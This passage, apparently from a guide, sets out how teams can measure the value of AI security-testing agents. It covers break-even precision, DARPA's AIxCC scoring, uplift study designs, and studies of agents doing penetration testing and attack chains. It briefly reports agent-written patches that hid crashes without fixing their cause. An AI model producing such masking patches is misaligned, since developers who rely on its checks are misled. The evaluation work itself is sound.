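In the worked example, checking the agent's reports took 80.5 hours and confirmed 29 findings. Whether that was a good use of the team's time depends on what a finding is worth and how much of the time was spent on false reports. A team can compare that value with the time spent by measuring both in hours.

### The break-even precision

Let p be the agent's precision, V the worth of a confirmed finding, c the cost of checking a real report and f the cost of checking a false one. With probability p a report is real, and the team gains V and spends c. Otherwise it spends f and gains nothing. Leaving duplicates aside, an average report is therefore worth

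net value per report = p(V − c) − (1 − p)f

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the precision at which the reports just pay for themselves:

break-even precision = f / (V − c + f)

V is the hardest of these to estimate. A simple measure is the tester time that a finding saves. If a hired tester usually makes 16 findings in 80 hours, a finding is worth about 5 hours. A real report takes 1 hour to check and a false one 2 hours, so the break-even precision is 2/(5 − 1 + 2), or one third. The agent's precision was 54%, so it comes out ahead:

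| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| 29 real reports, each worth 5 − 1 = 4 hours | +116 |
| 25 false reports at 2 hours each | −50 |
| 6 duplicates at 15 minutes each | −1.5 |
| Supervision during the run | −10 |
| **Net value** | **+54.5** |

The real and false reports together are worth 66 hours, and duplicates and supervision reduce that to 54.5. The computing bill reduces it further, though often only slightly. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average cost in the contest's final at about $152 per task. If staff time costs $100 an hour, a bill of that size would subtract about another hour and a half.

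Two agents that find a similar number of flaws can have very different net values. When Li and colleagues tested agents on live open-source projects, Codex filed 35 reports judged true and 9 judged false, while Claude Code filed 28 judged true and 103 judged false. Using the values from the worked example, the net value would be 122 hours for Codex's reports and minus 94 hours for Claude Code's.

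The break-even precision varies enormously with V and f. This table keeps c at 1 hour:

| Worth of a finding | False report takes 6 minutes | False report takes 30 minutes | False report takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 hours | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| 20 hours | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 500 hours | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

No single precision threshold can suit every team. If a finding is worth no more than the hour it takes to check, even an agent that is always right gives the team no net benefit.

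### The same agent on a well-tested system

Suppose the team now runs the agent on a system that testers have already gone over several times. The agent files 25 false reports, as before, but only 2 real ones. The result is

2 × 4 − 25 × 2 = −42 hours

and ten hours of supervision would make it −52. Precision has dropped from 54% to 7%, although the agent is no worse at its job. The number of flaws limits how many real reports it can file, while the number of false ones depends mostly on how much it examines. It would need 15 confirmed findings to pay for 25 false reports and the supervision.

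An agent that pays for itself on its first run may therefore lose money on its second, once the team has fixed the problems it found. The team can reduce this loss by keeping a list of rejected reports, so nobody spends two hours on the same mistake again.

This is the base-rate effect, and security researchers knew about it long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

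Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for signs of an attack. The example is a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two attacks a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. By Bayes' theorem,

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × a)

where b is the base rate (here 0.00002), d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. Even if the system detects every attack, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only two-thirds of alarms are real. With a detection rate of 70%, the share is still 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, at most 2% of alarms are real. The false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, and several of the systems that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this network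 could tolerate.

A security agent doesn't judge any such fixed number of records, and the assumption that it files 25 false reports on any target is only a guess. A good agent might file fewer false reports on sound code, or it might search longer and file more. The team can find out by running the agent on a test target with few planted flaws and many clean parts.

Low precision alone does not make a detector worthless, because errors differ in cost. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, therefore compare detectors by expected cost. In their main example, failing to respond to an attack costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. They take the base rate from a 1998 DARPA test with 43 attacks in 660,000 network sessions. At its best setting, their detector catches 72% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 15 of every 100,000 harmless sessions.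 Over the whole test, that works out as follows:

| | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 0 | 31 |
| Attacks missed | 43 | 12 |
| False alarms | 0 | 99 |
| Total cost, in units of one false alarm | 21,500 | about 6,100 |

Responding to the alarms cuts the cost by more than 70%, even though three-quarters of them are false. Ulvila and Gaffney would ignore every alarm only if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an attack. At that rate, about one alarm in 500 is real. This agrees with the break-even formula, which gives 1/501 when V − c = 500 and f = 1.

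They also find that, with two detectors that make independent errors, it is best to respond only if both raise an alarm when attacks are very rare, and if either does when attacks are more common. A team with two agents could similarly check only the reports that both agents make for a well-tested system, and every report for a new one. The two agents should run on different models so that their errors are fairly independent.

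### DARPA's price for errors

DARPA had to decide how much an error should cost when it designed the scoring for its AI Cyber Challenge. The systems in the final could submit four things: proofs of vulnerabilities, patches, verdicts on reports from a conventional scanner, and bundles that link items concerning the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the rules:

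| Submission | Points | Inaccurate if |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a vulnerability | 2 | the crash does not reproduce |
| Patch | 6 | it does not apply or build, fixes no known flaw, or is redundant |
| Verdict on a scanner report | 1 | it is wrong, or the system later replaced it |
| Bundle | Up to 7 | any link is wrong, or it repeats another bundle |

The points for the first three also depend on speed, through a time multiplier:

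time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

The points for a submission fall from full value at the start to half at the deadline. Systems had 12 hours to examine a whole program and 6 hours to examine a single change to a program. A proof submitted three hours into a 12-hour window would get a multiplier of 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and earn 1.75 of its 2 points.

A bundle that correctly links a proof and a patch earns half their combined points, and one that also links a scanner report can earn up to three more points. If any link is wrong, the system loses the points the bundle would have earned.

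Finally, an accuracy multiplier applies to the total for each challenge:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by accurate plus inaccurate ones. Some submissions count as neither. DARPA did not penalise duplicate proofs that reproduced a crash, or patches that built but failed the program's functional tests, because developers often need several attempts at a patch.

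Because of the fourth power, the penalty is mild at first but becomes severe as invalid proofs accumulate. This table shows how that would affect a system with ten valid proofs, each earning full points. The last column uses the checking times from the worked example.

| Invalid proofs | r | Accuracy multiplier | Score | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | +40 hours |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 18.8 | +20 hours |
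| 40 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 11.8 | −40 hours |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 6.9 | −140 hours |

The multiplier can shrink a discovery score almost to nothing, but only a wrong bundle can make it negative. On the well-tested system, with 2 real reports and 25 false ones, the multiplier would be 0.26, and the agent would still earn about one point for a run that took the team 42 hours.

This leniency is reasonable for proofs. A program can rerun a supposed crash and discard it if nothing happens, so an invalid proof takes almost no human time. But a developer may have to read a bad patch. Suppose a system has ten sound patches, worth 60 points, and ten doubtful ones that each have a 10% chance of being right. If it submits all twenty and one doubtful patch works, its score rises to 66 × 0.96, or about 63 points. At the worked example's rates, the doubtful patches would take 14 more hours of developers' time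 than they were worth. Zhang, Park and colleagues explain that DARPA wanted to tolerate a reasonable rate of errors so that the teams would try new techniques.

Even so, inaccuracy decided second place in the final. Theori's system lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier, the largest penalty of any team:

| | Before penalties | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
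| Theori | 227.0 | −16.3 | 210.7 |

Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so the penalty cost Theori $1.5 million. Only 31.7% of its patches were accurate, compared with 79.2% for Trail of Bits and 83.8% for the winner. Most of the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang, Park and colleagues suspect that the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The rules counted duplicates as errors, as Theori mentions in its summary of the scoring.

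Another team, Fuzzing Brain, had a patch accuracy of 23.3% and lost 13.5 points to the penalty, but it would have finished fourth either way. The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so a burst of bad patches reduced the score for that challenge only. Theori lost about 7% of its points. The second- and third-place systems had both stopped working partway through the final, so a few more hours of running could also have changed the order.

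### What an F-score leaves out

Researchers more often combine precision and recall into an F-score than apply a penalty like DARPA's. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the F-score unsuitable in most contexts. Its main problem for a security team is that it doesn't account for how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) makes this criticism of F1 and proposes replacing it with a score that includes the relative harm of the two errors.

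Suppose two agents search a target with 40 known flaws:

| | Cautious agent | Thorough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings | 20 | 30 |
| False reports | 10 | 35 |
| F1 | 57% | 57% |
| F0.5 | 63% | 50% |
| Net value if a finding is worth 5 hours | +60 hours | +50 hours |
| Net value if a finding is worth 20 hours | +360 hours | +500 hours |

Both agents have the same F1 score, but the cautious agent has a higher F0.5. The cautious agent is the right choice for a team that values a finding at 5 hours, but not for one that values it at 20. Neither score reflects this difference because their formulas don't include V, c or f.

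An F-score does imply a price for errors, but the price changes with the agent's performance. *Cost-Sensitive Feature Selection by Optimizing F-Measures* (2019) gives the implied costs as 1 + β² − r for a miss and r for a false positive. Here r is the F-score itself, and β is 1 for F1 and 0.5 for F0.5. It follows that extra reports raise the score only if

precision of the extra reports > F-score / (1 + β²)

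The agent in the worked example has an F1 of 59%, so extra reports raise F1 if more than 29% of them are real. For F0.5, the threshold is 44%. The team's own break-even precision is 33%, which lies between the two, so either score can mislead it:

- If the agent files ten more reports and three are real, F1 rises slightly, but the team loses 2 hours.
- If four of the ten are real, F0.5 falls, but the team gains 4 hours.

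On the well-tested system, a much smaller share of extra reports would have to be real to raise F1. Even if the agent found both remaining flaws, its F1 would be only 14%, and extra reports would raise that score if more than 7% of them were real. The reviewers would still spend two hours on each false report.

F-scores are useful for a rough ranking when nobody knows what a finding is worth. But a published comparison should also give the numbers of confirmed findings, false reports and duplicates, so that each team can decide how much weight to give each. Conde and colleagues recommend reporting at least the total running time and monetary cost of each run, since agents with similar results can differ greatly in cost. The comparison should also include the hours reviewers spent.

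### When one flaw pays for everything

Finding a single critical flaw can justify the time spent checking hundreds of false reports. If the flaw is worth 500 hours, it offsets 249 false reports at two hours each. If one of the two real flaws on the well-tested system were worth that much, a loss of 42 hours would become a gain of 453.

The formula can handle this if V becomes an average over flaws of different severity:

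V = share of critical findings × their worth + share of other findings × their worth

But the value of finding a critical flaw depends on how likely an attacker is to use it. If a breach would cause 5,000 hours of work and there is a 10% chance that an attacker would find and use the flaw before anyone fixed it, finding the flaw is worth 500 hours. The team also has to estimate how often the agent finds such a flaw. If a typical run on the well-tested system loses 52 hours, including supervision, the agent must find an extra flaw worth 500 hours in slightly more than one run in ten to break even.

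A critical flaw is also worth nothing if the reviewers dismiss it along with the false reports. Axelsson assumed that a security officer might tolerate half of all alarms being false, and considered even that optimistic. The evidence came from studies of people running power stations and paper mills, because nobody had done the experiment in computer security. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of real findings, V in the formula should be multiplied by 0.8. This loss matters most to teams that are counting on one rare, valuable finding.

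### Cheaper checking

A team can also make a noisy agent worthwhile by reducing f. If a program rejects most false reports and the average time spent on each one falls from two hours to six minutes, the break-even precision drops from 33% to about 2%. The run on the well-tested system then saves 5.5 hours, before subtracting supervision time, instead of losing 42.

One way to keep false positives from wasting analysts' time is to require a working proof. The AI Cyber Challenge required an input that triggers the flaw, and Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* welcomes the rule for this reason. But Dolan-Gavitt (2025), who works for the vendor XBOW, rejects the idea in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that false positives will go away if agents can run commands and try to confirm their own findings.

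Any filter may discard real findings too, so the formula for a whole run needs two more terms:

net value = real reports × share kept × (V − c) − false reports × share kept × f

The best filter that Xiong and Zhang tested on the OWASP Benchmark kept 78% of the real vulnerabilities and about 6% of the false alarms. If a filter did as well on the agent's reports, and its own running cost were negligible, the results before supervision would be:

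| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example (29 real, 25 false) | +66 hours | +87 hours |
| Well-tested system (2 real, 25 false) | −42 hours | +3 hours |
| Well-tested system, one flaw worth 500 hours | +453 hours | +389 hours |

The filter helps in the first two cases but not in the third, where a 22% chance of losing the critical flaw outweighs the filter's savings. A team that justifies a noisy agent by the rare critical flaw it finds therefore can't assume that a filter will remove the noise without risking that flaw. The team could use the filter to decide which reports people check first, without deleting the rest.

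### When somebody else pays

So far, the team that runs the agent has also done the checking. When the reports go to an open-source project, its maintainers pay c and f, and the person who sends the reports pays neither. A sender who spends s hours on each report and receives a reward worth B hours for each confirmed finding gains

sender's net value per report = pB − s

Suppose sending a report takes five minutes and the reward is worth five hours of the sender's time. The sender breaks even at a precision of under 2%. If 2 of 100 reports are real, the sender comes out nearly two hours ahead, while the maintainers lose 188 hours before paying the rewards. This incentive to send mostly false reports helps explain why curl stopped paying for them, though its later experience shows that senders can overload a project even when it pays nothing.

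To judge the agent's value to everyone, an evaluator should add up the gains and losses of both sides. Changing the sender's behaviour requires shifting some of the burden back to the sender. If the project charged the equivalent of two hours for every false report, the sender's break-even precision would rise to about 30%, close to the maintainers' 33%. But a charge would also put off honest beginners, who make mistakes too. DARPA's accuracy multiplier is a charge of this kind, since it makes the sender bear part of the burden of a bad submission. The guide describes maintainers and contributors as the people the systems should benefit.

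### Findings that nobody fixes

A confirmed finding improves security only if somebody acts on it. If V is the worth of a flaw that the team goes on to fix, the formula becomes

net value per report = p(fix rate × V − c) − (1 − p)f

If the team in the worked example fixes only half of the confirmed flaws, the break-even precision rises from 33% to 57%, and the net value of the whole run falls from +54.5 hours to −18. The team would have to fix at least 19 of the 29 flaws for the net value to be positive. If it fixed only one in five, an average finding would be worth no more than the time it took to check, and no level of precision would produce a net gain. These figures are slightly too pessimistic because an unfixed finding may still have some value, such as when the team shuts down the affected service or watches it more closely.

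DARPA's scoring reflects the same concern. A proof alone earns at most 2 points, while a proof, a working patch and a correct link between them earn 12. In the final, the systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. They patched a smaller share of the flaws that nobody had planted, 12 of the 25 counted by Zhang, Park and colleagues.

An agent that writes patches can raise the fix rate, but somebody has to check the patches too. Zhang, Park and colleagues tested two simple patching agents, both using the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the contest's planted flaws. In 20 of 53 cases for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other, human reviewers found that a patch was wrong even though it had passed every automatic check. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others broke part of the program. The manual review took two person-weeks. Current models probably write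 better patches, but a team that relies on agent-written patches to raise its fix rate should add the time spent reviewing them to c.

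## Comparing a team's results with and without the agent

An agent with a positive net value may still not improve the team's results, because the team could have spent the hours it spent on the agent on something more useful. To find out whether the agent helps, the team has to compare its results with and without it.

### Choosing a baseline

"Without the agent" can mean at least three things, and each answers a different question.

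| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| The scanners the team already runs | Does the agent find anything that cheap automatic tools miss? |
| Human testers | Could the agent replace some of the testing that people do? |
| Testers with a general AI assistant | Is a specialised agent worth paying for on top of the assistant? |

The choice of baseline can affect the measured gain more than the agent does. In *Beyond Automation*, testers with a general coding agent made nearly three times as many findings as testers without AI. A vendor whose product did as well as that coding agent could advertise the same gain, but a team that already uses a coding agent would see no improvement.

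Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that every uplift result is relative to some existing technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before AI coding assistants. The most useful baseline for a buyer is whatever the team would do with the same money and hours without the agent. In late 2026, that usually includes using an AI assistant.

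### Counting only what the agent adds

An agent can beat a good tester and still add little, if it finds only what the team would have found anyway. Suppose a team has 160 hours to test the online shop. Without the agent, its testers find 26 flaws. With the agent, they spend 90.5 hours supervising the run and checking its reports, as in the worked example, and have 69.5 hours left for their own testing:

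| | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the agent | 29 |
| Found by the testers in their remaining 69.5 hours | 14 |
| Found by both | 9 |
| **Total with the agent (29 + 14 − 9)** | 34 |
| **Total without the agent** | 26 |
| **Uplift** | 8 |

The uplift is 8 findings. A vendor could advertise 29, or the 20 that the testers missed while checking reports, but the testers would have found many of those 20 themselves if they had spent the full 160 hours testing.

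A comparison should therefore list the findings that only the agent made and those that only the testers made, with their severities. The testers' list is just as useful for planning because it shows what the team would miss if it relied on the agent alone, which here is five flaws.

### Five ways to compare

| Design | What the team does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Compares this year's results with last year's | Whether results changed | Other things changed too |
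| Agent against humans | Gives both the same target | Whether the agent could do a tester's job | Nobody uses the agent as a helper |
| Random assignment | Gives the agent to a random half of the testers | How much the agent helps | Needs many testers |
| Crossover | Has each tester work once with the agent and once without | How much the agent helps | Testers may carry lessons from one session to the next |
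| Staged rollout | Gives the agent to some groups first and the rest later | How much it helps in everyday work | Findings in real systems have no answer key |

Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest to make and the least reliable. In Hack The Box's contests, three teams cleared every challenge in 2025 and fifteen did in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the challenges, the entrants and their tools all changed between the two years, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the increase.

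A staged rollout deals with this by using the groups that are still waiting as a comparison. Suppose the groups with the agent go from 10 confirmed findings a month to 16, while the waiting groups go from 9 to 12. The estimated effect is

(16 − 10) − (12 − 9) = 3 findings a month

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 6. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers staged rollouts underused, since companies often introduce products in stages anyway. The order in which groups get the agent has to be random, or at least unrelated to how good the groups are. If the keenest group goes first, the result will partly reflect its keenness.

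Random assignment has its own problems when the treatment is an AI model. People in the group without AI can often open a chatbot in another window, whereas patients in a drug trial can't get an unapproved drug elsewhere. The model can also change during the study. One expert saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted, although its name was the same and no change had been announced. Because a model can change, Conde and colleagues recommend testing two agents in parallel, or as close together in time as possible.

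### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, by researchers mostly at Stanford, describes the best-known contest between an agent and human testers. The target was a large research university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 hosts. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours testing it. Each had an account with student permissions.

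The researchers entered two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In both, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the agent submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other, the mixed version, rotated among five supervising models from three companies and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran once for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten hours.

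| | Reports | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 3 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 4 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 7 |

The mixed version did better than nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version did better than five. Both versions were much less accurate than the professionals, whose 71 reports included only one false report and one duplicate. The GPT-5 version filed six valid reports, four false ones and one duplicate, so its precision was 60%, excluding the duplicate.

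The ranking depends on how the researchers scored each valid finding:

score = complexity + severity points

complexity = detection + exploitation, if the tester exploited the flaw

complexity = detection − 0.2 × exploitation, if the tester only verified it

Detection and exploitation are each rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. Severity points use the *Beyond Automation* scale, with 8 for a critical flaw and 5 for a high-severity one.

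Awarding points for complexity rewards skill, which the researchers wanted to measure, but makes the score a poor guide to value. One critical flaw on the network was a remote console that gave anyone who could reach it control of a Windows machine. It was rated 1 for detection and 1 for exploitation, and its severity added 8, so exploiting it earned 10 points. A less severe flaw rated 2 and 8, with 5 points for severity, would earn 15. The network's owner would want to fix the console first because it is so easy to exploit. On severity points alone, Professional 4 would have won. The mixed version would still have come second, so its good result doesn't depend on the complexity points.

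Some of the false reports came from misread login pages. ARTEMIS tried default passwords on a device, received a reply that usually means success, and reported that it had got in, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen that at once. ARTEMIS also had trouble with the remote console, which needs a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw in the console, while ARTEMIS reported minor configuration problems on the same device and moved on.

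In another case, working without a browser helped ARTEMIS. An old Dell server-management controller used such outdated encryption that modern browsers refused to open its page. According to the researchers, the professionals gave up at that point, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited the controller. This is the study's clearest example of a finding that only the agent made, though there were probably others. Judging by the titles in the published list, none of the professionals reported the DNS flaw or the malware-hosting file server that the mixed version found.

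A second professional would also have added findings. The ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws, and most of these were each found by only one or two people. A team choosing between an agent and another tester should compare what each would add to the existing team, which the study's rankings don't measure.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints, at five levels of detail, about four flaws that it had missed and the professionals had found. It found each flaw at least once, and the researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. That is plausible, but they tried each level only once per flaw, and the results were erratic. ARTEMIS found the remote console when told only which host to examine, but missed it when given the most detailed hints.

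The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed version $59, against about $60 for an average American penetration tester. These figures cover only the AI companies' charges. A researcher watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them, and one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Other people checked the reports. If the researcher's time alone cost $60 an hour, ten hours would come to:

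| | AI charges | Watching | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | $600 | 6 | $130 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | $590 | $600 | 9 | $132 |
| Average professional, at $60 an hour | $600 | – | 6.9 | $87 |

Without paying someone to watch the agent, the two versions would cost $30 and $66 per valid finding. Whether the agent was cheaper than a professional therefore depends on how closely someone has to watch it. If one person watched several runs at once, the cost per finding would fall between the watched and unwatched figures.

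The test was also easier than a real attack, because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS's scaffold after studying how Professional 2 had worked on this network. If that was the mixed version, it had an advantage that it wouldn't have elsewhere. However, all the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers acknowledge that one run of each version gave them too little data for statistical tests.

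### RAND's trial and its re-test

Measuring what people gain from AI requires giving it to some of them and not to others. Aguirre and colleagues at the research organisation RAND ran such a study for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave 157 people security challenges and let half of them use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants represented low-skilled attackers, but a security team could use the same design.

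The challenges included three complete attack chains. With few exceptions, AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed them. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. The novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started.

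The 18-point difference between novices with and without AI was not statistically significant, but the trial is consistent with a very large effect as well as with none. If novices made up half of each group, about 39 had AI and 39 didn't, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 points either way. Refusals probably also reduced the effect, since half of the people with AI had a model decline to answer at least once.

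The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People had spent up to eight hours on the harder ones, usually without success. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

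The re-test had no control group, and nobody was defending the systems. The missing control group matters little for the harder chains, because the original trial had shown that almost nobody could complete them unaided. The re-test is weaker evidence for the easiest chain, which some people managed alone. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so not every run had a clean start.

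The two studies used models of different ages and also used them differently. In the trial, people asked a chatbot for advice and did the work themselves, while in the re-test an agent did nearly all the work. A team that saw little benefit from chatbots in 2025 therefore has no good reason to expect equally little from an agent.

### Why finishing times mislead

Among the people who completed a challenge in RAND's trial, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because the comparison leaves out everyone who failed.

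Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the people who finish are no longer alike if AI helps more of them to finish. Suppose each group has 40 novices and eight hours:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled novices who finish | 4, in 3 hours each | 4, in 2 hours each |
| Other novices who finish | 0 | 7, in 5 hours each |
| Novices who don't finish | 36 | 29 |
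| **Average time of those who finish** | 3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| **Average time of everyone, counting failures as 8 hours** | 7.5 hours | 6.9 hours |

AI made the skilled novices faster and let seven others finish who would otherwise have failed. The average time among those who finished still rose, because the seven were slow. The bias can also favor AI, for instance if AI leads struggling people to give up sooner. Counting every failure at the full time limit, as the restricted mean does for agents that find nothing, avoids this bias.

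### Testing each person both ways

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues used a crossover to study reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. They had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two programs, one with a language model's help and one without, in random order. Participants then explained in writing how to get at a secret in each program. Two researchers independently graded the 96 explanations from 0 to 8 and gave identical marks to 82 of them.

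The model's help raised the main measure, points of understanding per minute, by about 98% for novices but made no significant difference for experts. The experts got through standard algorithms faster but spent longer on code unique to the program.

The most relevant result for security testing is that three participants described a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, that didn't exist. The model had suggested it when they asked for vulnerabilities, and they spent far longer than average on the functions in question. Participants who asked the model for vulnerabilities more often also tended to understand less, although they may have asked because they were already stuck.

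Many experts rated features useful even when those features had made no measurable difference to their work, so asking testers isn't a reliable way to decide whether an agent helps. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and participants could read the code but not run it, so the size of the effects probably won't carry over to current agents.

A crossover depends on having two targets of similar difficulty. Basque and colleagues matched theirs on length and other measures of complexity, then checked that people without AI did about equally well on both. In return, a crossover needs far fewer people, because it compares each person with themselves. If ρ is the correlation between the same person's results on the two targets, then

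testers needed with random assignment / testers needed with a crossover = 2 / (1 − ρ)

The professionals in the Stanford study made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, with a standard deviation of 3.6. With that much variation, a two-group experiment would need about 104 testers in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two findings per tester. A crossover would need about 16 testers if ρ is 0.7. Few security teams have 104 testers, so a crossover is often the only practical experiment.

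### When teams choose their own group

The largest comparison of people with and without AI agents comes from a contest rather than an experiment in this sense. In November 2025, Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 958 human teams and 120 teams with AI agents. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Across all teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams.

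Hack The Box calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind. All teams faced the same challenges, but they chose which group to join, so some of the 3.2-fold difference must come from who entered. People who can set up a hacking agent probably know more about security than the average entrant, and AI teams also had separate prizes to compete for. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes entering with a purpose-built agent and urging it to try new approaches whenever it gave up. The agent solved 38 of 45 flags and came fifth. More than half of the human teams that tried a challenge solved none, so many of them were probably beginners or lost interest.

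Comparing only strong teams removes part of this bias. According to SecurityBrief, among the top 5%, the AI teams solved 27% of challenges and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.69. But this sample is small, since 5% of 120 teams is only six.

The best human team beat the best AI team, but this is weak evidence that top people are still ahead, because there were eight times as many human teams. If the two groups had been equally good, a human team would have had an 89% chance of winning overall (958/1,078). Among teams that solved anything, the AI teams were also slightly slower on average. This could again be due to the bias in finishing times, since the agents may have helped weaker teams to solve challenges, but slowly.

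Researchers can avoid self-selection by running the agents themselves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* tested 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same new challenges that human teams had faced in a live contest. The more advanced combinations beat most of the human teams in about a fifth of the total running time. This test is better evidence about the agents than NeuroGrid, but it doesn't measure what a team would gain by using one.

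### What a few runs can show

Agents are expensive to test, so many comparisons rest on three or so runs each. Conde and colleagues recommend reporting two statistics for such comparisons. Welch's t-test asks how surprising the observed difference would be if the two agents were really equally good:

t = difference between the averages / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two agents' results, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The test suits agents because it doesn't assume that their results vary equally from run to run. A larger t gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this big if the agents didn't really differ.

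Cohen's d expresses the size of the difference relative to that variation:

d = difference between the averages / pooled standard deviation

Over three runs each, PentAGI with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score 12.35 points higher than Strix with the same model. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05, but the effect size (Cohen's d) was 2.2, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. Conde and colleagues argue that ignoring such a large effect because of the p-value would mean dismissing a real difference as noise.

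They are right that a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two agents are equal. But d is not independent evidence. With n runs of each agent,

t = d × √(n/2)

so with three runs, a d of 2.17 always gives a t of 2.66 and a p-value of about 0.06. The two statistics present the same information in different forms. Although the formula for d doesn't include the number of runs, its accuracy depends heavily on it. The 95% confidence interval for this d goes from just below 0 to about 4.3, so the true effect could be enormous or absent. Small samples also exaggerate d on average. The standard correction, which Basque and colleagues apply to their smaller samples, would reduce 2.17 to about 1.7.

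The 0.8 convention for d is also doubtful here because it comes from research on people, who differ a lot from one another. Two agents whose scores each vary by only half a point between runs would have a d of 2 if they differed by a single point, which no team would care about. The difference in ordinary units, with its confidence interval, is more useful. For PentAGI and Strix, that is 12 points of F1, with an interval from about −1 to 25.

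The more comparisons a team makes, the more likely it is that some will look significant by chance. Conde and colleagues ran 24 tests, comparing six pairs of configurations on four measures. If there were no real differences, about one test would still be significant by chance. Eight were, so some of the differences are probably real. But none of the eight would remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which Basque and colleagues use. The team should choose one main measure before the first run and treat the others as secondary.

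A team needs about 6 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 2, and about 17 runs of each for a d of 1. More runs on the same target make the comparison more precise for that target only. To learn how the agents compare in general, the team should spread its runs over more targets.

### A trial that a team could run

Suppose the company behind the online shop has eight testers and is deciding whether to buy an agent. It could run a crossover like this.

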